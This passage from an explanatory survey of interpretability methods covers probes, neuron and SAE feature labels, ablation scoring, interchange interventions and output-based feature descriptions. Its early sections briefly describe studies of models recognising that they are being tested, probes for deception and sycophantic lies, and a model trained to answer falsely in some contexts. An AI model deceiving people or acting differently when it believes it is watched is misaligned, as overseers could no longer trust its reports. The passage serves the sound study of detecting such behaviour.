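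Another approach is to write matched pairs of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction from 16 such pairs. The two prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, but one presents the task as a test and the other as a user's request. This keeps format from correlating with whether the prompt is presented as a test. But some of the prompts mention a test explicitly, so the direction could represent talk about tests rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested.

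Comparing a probe with a classifier that reads only the text can also reveal that the probe detects something correlated with the concept it is named for. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes for harmful requests and found that simple methods based on short word sequences did about as well. Controlled experiments showed that the probes had learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions.

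The property a probe is meant to detect can be perfectly correlated with another property in the probe's training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a model trained to give true answers in some contexts and false ones in others. In the honest contexts, "true" and "the answer the model is supposed to give" are the same, so no amount of data from them can show which one a probe has learned. The two are opposites in the deceptive contexts, so a probe that tracked the prescribed answer there with an AUROC of 0.95 would have an AUROC of 0.05 for truth. A probe trained on both kinds of context recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations, so a score that low does not show that the model no longer represents the truth.

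### Do truth probes transfer?

Researchers can also test a probe on a new dataset, where the old correlations may be absent or reversed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains probes on simple factual statements and tests them on negated ones. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on the simple statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe would do this if it tracked whether the words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, and ignored the "not". In the middle layers, the probes handled negation well.

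What a probe detects can depend on the model as well as the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests whether truth probes transfer to negated statements on six topics. The probes transferred on none of the topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 3.1 8B, and all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. A failure in a small model therefore doesn't show that truth probes in general detect something other than truth.

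Even when a probe succeeds on negation, "truth" may be too broad a label for what it detects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes for five types of truth each transferred well to the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes from different tasks mostly point in very different directions, and that they transfer only when their directions are similar.

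Probes for deception have the same problem. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of contrasting instructions used to create the training data explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. The best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is inflated because they chose the matches after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggested that such a gain is possible when the type of deception is known beforehand.

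Better transfer across datasets doesn't always confirm that a probe detects what its label names. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds an instruction that asks the model to classify the input before a probe reads its activations. This made harmful and harmless inputs easier to separate across datasets, largely regardless of which criterion the instruction named.

### Labelling a probe blind

People who know what a probe is supposed to detect may see that property in its examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias. They note that researchers often scrutinise directions found without a target property but rarely question those trained to detect one.

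The remedy is to treat the probe as an unlabelled unit. A researcher runs it on ordinary data and gives examples from its whole activation range to an explainer, without the probe's name. The researcher then tests whether the explainer's label or the probe's name better predicts its activations on new inputs, in a paired test if possible. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to this when they ran their probe for ChatGPT's writing on ordinary text. Anyone who labelled it from those activations would have written "punctuation". However, the probe was trained only on final tokens, so its activations in the middle of a text are weaker evidence of what it detects than the difference in how the training texts ended.

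Kim and colleagues, who devised TCAV, used a similar check on images. They trained a direction for "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, like those on a business suit. Someone who saw only those pictures would be unlikely to guess "CEO" and might reasonably label the direction "suits" instead.

Even an accurately labelled probe may detect information that the model never uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by changing the activations.

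## Does the label describe what the unit does?

Neurons and SAE features can have the same problem as probes. A label may predict a unit's activations perfectly without showing what those activations do. The label "full stops" fits OpenAI's example neuron whether the neuron signals that a capital letter is coming or counts sentences. To find out what it does, researchers have to change its activation and look at how the model's output changes.

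### Replacing activations with predictions

OpenAI's 2023 work included a test of this kind, called ablation scoring. It runs the model on the same text three times: once normally, once with the neuron's activations replaced by those a simulator predicts from the label, and once with the neuron fixed at its average. Bau Lab gives the formula:

ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] ÷ E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

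Here m(x) is the model's probabilities for each next token in text x, n is the neuron's activation, s(x) is the simulator's prediction of it, and μ is the neuron's average activation. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is an average over texts. Suppose replacing the neuron's activations with the predictions changes the output by an average JSD of 0.03, and replacing them with μ changes it by 0.04. The score is then 1 − 0.03 ÷ 0.04, or 0.25. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions that do only as well as μ score 0.

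The method takes a lot of compute because each neuron needs its own runs of the model, whereas a single normal run gives the activations of all neurons. OpenAI therefore mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activations, which it found to be a reasonable proxy.

The two scores should be mathematically related. With well-scaled predictions, a correlation of r leaves a share 1 − r² of the neuron's variance unexplained. For small changes, the JSD grows roughly with the square of the error, so the ablation score should be about r². Oikarinen and Weng found a clear quadratic relationship in an image classifier. A correlation of 0.2 would give an ablation score of only 0.04, which may help explain why, as they report, most of OpenAI's labels scored close to 0 when the test used only random text.

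Ablation scoring penalises the mistakes that most affect the model's output, but it doesn't test whether a label describes the neuron's effect. If the label "full stops" led to perfect predictions of the neuron's activations, it would score 1 whether the neuron promoted capital letters or counted sentences.

### Swapping one year for another

Huang and colleagues test more directly whether a neuron carries the concept in its label through to the output. Their method is called an interchange intervention. Suppose a neuron's label is "years":

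1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but give the neuron the activation recorded in step 1. Let the rest of the model run as usual.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't control the year in this task.

The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the expected answer. The model must do the task perfectly without the swap, since otherwise a wrong answer after the swap could be the model's own error.

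Huang and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 XL with six concepts, including numbers, verbs and places. They tested each concept on two tasks, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometres, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. Because many neurons had similar labels, the researchers swapped neurons in groups. They chose each group at random, by the scores of GPT-4's labels for the concept, or by how selectively the neurons activated on words for the concept.

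On most tasks, changing even the neurons with the highest-scoring labels had about as much effect as changing random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than chance, but much worse than neurons chosen by activation. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

Information about inputs can still help predict effects. Selection by activation also used only information about inputs, and it found neurons with strong effects. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons it ranked highest accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. This method had the advantage of using words from the test prompts. But GPT-4's labels were also often wrong about which inputs activate a neuron, which may explain some of their failure here.

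A failed swap is also evidence about only one task. Huang and colleagues point out that one neuron labelled "numerical values" might detect numbers while another with the same label compares them. The second neuron could matter for deciding which of two years is later but not for converting miles.

### Is a single neuron the wrong thing to test?

If a hundred neurons each carry part of the year, changing one leaves the other 99 unchanged, and the model will probably still answer 2024. The label "years" could fairly describe what the neuron contributes, even though it has too little influence to change the answer by itself. Huang and colleagues accept this argument and conclude that individual neurons are not the best units for studying causal effects.

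The argument is a less convincing defence of the labels, because *groups* of neurons chosen by their labels did no better than random groups on most tasks. The groups that did have strong effects were also large. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so 20% of the first layer is 1,280. Changing so many neurons at once reveals little about any one label.

SAE features may be better units for such tests, because amplifying a single feature can visibly change what a model writes. But researchers often push a feature far above its usual activation, whereas a swap uses a value that the neuron takes on a real prompt. Amplification therefore shows what the feature can do, but may not show what it does in ordinary text.

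### Labels based on outputs

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) label a feature using the tokens it makes more or less likely, which they find in two ways.

The cheaper one, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It treats the feature's direction **v** as if it were the model's final internal vector:

**w** = W LayerNorm(**v**)

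LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The highest entries in **w** belong to the tokens the feature promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses most. GPT-4o mini writes a label from the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens. The calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output, which may be why these labels describe a feature's effects less well in early layers.

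The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random snippets with and without the feature set to a high value. It averages the change in each token's logit and gives the explainer the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

Understanding a feature can require knowing both what activates it and which words it promotes. For example, one feature activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. Neither fact explains much alone, but together they suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

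Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the labels in two ways. In the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label, and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model under study continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They repeated this with two random features, and a judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

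Labels from the strongest examples usually did better on the input test, and output-based labels usually did better on the output test, often by wide margins. The design partly explains this, since each test used the kind of evidence that one kind of label came from. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels from the strongest examples passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for labels from VocabProj, an output-based method.

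Combining the methods generally helped. For features of Gemma 2 2B, combined labels beat the best single method by 6–10 percentage points on both tests. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence generally worked best for the input test, and joining the finished labels worked best for the output test. Asking a model to summarise the separate labels gave worse results. The main case where combining didn't help was Transluce's labels for Llama neurons, which were already the best of many candidates. They passed the input test 90% of the time, and no combination exceeded 87%.

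Both tests are lenient, so a label that is much too broad could pass them. Any difference in average activation, however small, is enough to pass the input test, and the output judge only has to distinguish the feature from two random ones.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE features, using labels that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the labels | Share of features |
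|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Output-based labels can also suggest inputs that might activate "dead" features, which have never activated on a given dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built 1,600 prompts for each dead feature from its output label and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Among dead features in the residual stream (the running vector that all layers read from and add to), 62% activated on at least one prompt, but only 9% did in MLP layers, which contain the neurons. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. With so many attempts per feature, random tokens might have activated some of these features too.

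Labels based on the tokens a feature promotes are limited by the model's vocabulary. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text may not promote any particular words, so a list of promoted tokens would be a poor basis for its label.

### Scoring a label on amplified text

Paulo and colleagues score output-based labels by how well they fit the text a model writes when a feature is amplified. For each feature, they take 40 passages and cut each one off at the first token that activates the feature. They give an explainer ten of these passages, along with the tokens whose probability rises most under amplification, and it writes a label. For scoring, the model continues each of the other 30 passages by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified.

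A scorer then reads each text, followed by the statement that it contains "an amplified amount of" something, and gives a probability for the label as the missing words. The intervention score is

S = E[ln P(label | amplified text)] − E[ln P(label | normal text)]

If the averages are −3 and −5, S is 2, so amplification typically makes the label about e², or 7.4, times as probable.

Amplifying a feature strongly enough can make the model repeat the same words whatever the prompt, and that effect would be very easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust each feature's amplification until all the features change the model's next-token probabilities by about the same amount, and compare scores only between equally strong effects.

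In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, trained SAE features scored higher than features of a random SAE, and real labels scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores were low in early layers, whose effects have to pass through many more layers before they reach the output.

One feature makes the model write words about reputation. Its input label scored 0.6 on detection, where guessing scores 0.5. The feature activates where a word about reputation is likely to come next, and many different sentences can lead to such a word. Paulo and colleagues argue that features like this are easier to label by their effects, because describing the inputs would require the explainer to infer much of what the model computes before that point.

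Each feature had two labels, one for its inputs, scored by fuzzing, and one for its effects, scored by intervention. Across features, the two scores had a slight negative correlation, so features with easily described inputs were, if anything, slightly less likely to have easily described effects. Because the scores were for different labels, the correlation doesn't show that accurate input labels are bad descriptions of effects.

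### An agent that labels both ends

The agent in *From Input to Output*, a paper from September 2026, writes three descriptions of each SAE feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are related. For example, a feature might activate on "cat" and "kitten" and promote "cute" and "lovely". The third description would be that the feature links cats to affectionate language. The agent scores all three and revises those that score badly, for up to ten rounds.

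The input score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of fitting texts that activate the feature and the share of similar but non-fitting texts that don't. The output score is

(increase in logits for promoted tokens that fit the label − decrease for suppressed tokens that fit it) ÷ total increase for all promoted tokens

Suppose the feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "whiskers" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The label "affectionate words" scores (3 + 2) ÷ 6, or 0.83. "Adjectives for animals" scores (3 + 2 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67, because it also covers "fierce". A language model rates the description of the relation from 1 to 5.

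On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, the new agent's average input score was 91%, compared with 78% for SAGE, the agent described earlier. Its average output score was 67%, compared with 28% for TokenChange. The new agent revises its labels to raise these scores, while TokenChange writes each label once, so a large gap is not surprising. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 94% on input and 55% on output on 25 features when it had no spending limit, but it used about 18 times as many tokens as the new agent.

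In the paper, 215 features had input and output labels that both met the required scores. The two labels expressed the same concept for only 29% of these features, and different but related concepts for 64%. For example, one feature activates on tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. For the other 7%, the labels had no evident connection, as with a feature that activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

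The 64% may be too high, because it is easy to think of a connection between two lists of words after seeing them. For example, one feature activates on "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "disgusting", and the agent explains that isolation evokes negative feelings. Two human experts mostly agreed with the automatic ratings of such explanations, but they could have found the same connections plausible. To test this, researchers could pair each feature's input label with another feature's output label and count how often the judge still finds a relation. The share of features with *equivalent* labels doesn't depend on these explanations, and it is low both in this study and in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison.

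The agent's descriptions also seem useful for steering, which means amplifying a feature to make a model write about a concept. Across 500 concepts, the researchers got results 23% better when they used the descriptions to choose features than when they made no selection. An existing filter based only on output scores did slightly worse than no selection.

### Showing a visual feature's effect

An image model's feature may have no promoted words, but researchers can show its effect as a picture. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, a paper from November 2026, do this for SAE features in vision transformers. Such a model represents each patch of an image as a vector **h**. To change a feature, they calculate

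**h**′ = **h** + (γ − 1) z **w**

where z is the feature's activation on the patch and **w** is its direction. Setting γ to 2 doubles the feature's contribution and setting it to 0 removes it. They change only the patches where the feature is most active, and a decoder turns the altered vectors back into an image.

Amplifying a feature can separate properties that occur in the same place in an image. The images that most strongly activated one feature suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but they also fitted a certain tail pose or a bird in flight. When Gu and colleagues amplified the feature, the tail turned brighter and whiter, which suggested that the feature represented the tail's colour.

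In a test of how much such pictures help, GPT-5.6 Terra received different kinds of evidence about a feature and had to choose which of two similar images would activate it more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for features of DINOv3, an image model, on four image collections. Guessing gives 50%.

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written label | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
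| Strongest images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strongest images and altered images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding altered images raised accuracy by 1–2 percentage points on the birds and cars, and slightly lowered it on ImageNet. Adding ordinary images that barely activate the feature helped more on all four collections, and these images are much easier to obtain. The written label was less useful on all four collections than the images that activate the feature most strongly, even though the same model had written it.

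The altered images are not always reliable. Changing a patch feature moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64% of the time, compared with 87% for features of the vector that summarises the whole image. The decoder can't produce an image directly from that vector, so Gu and colleagues identify the patch features that influence it most and change those together.

These pictures also show less than the experiments on language models do. They show which visual property a feature represents, such as the whiteness of a bird's tail, but not whether the model uses that property to identify the bird.

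### Is a label for inputs enough?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a feature's meaning depends on both its causes and its effects, so a label that covers only the inputs is incomplete. Effects also matter in practice, according to Huang and colleagues, because an engineer who wants to remove a concept from a model will not affect the model's behaviour by changing neurons that merely respond to the concept. OpenAI warns that its labels describe correlations and may fail on new kinds of text, where Paulo and colleagues expect causal evidence to hold up better.

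Under Paulo and colleagues' main definition, by contrast, a good label only has to distinguish the contexts that activate a feature from those that don't. Researchers can test whether a label does this, and for some purposes it is all that matters. A company that uses a feature to flag dangerous requests needs to know which requests will activate it, whether or not the model itself uses the feature.

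An output label can also hide a problem that an input label would reveal. The neuron from the chest X-ray example, which activates on hospital markings, might strongly raise the predicted probability of pneumonia. The label "promotes pneumonia" would then be true and supported by good causal evidence, but a doctor who read it would not know that the neuron responds to hospital markings rather than signs of disease.

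Both kinds of label are therefore legitimate, but neither can replace the other. "Activates on rivers in flood" is a reasonable label for U on the evidence so far, but "the river-flood unit" also suggests an effect that nobody has tested.
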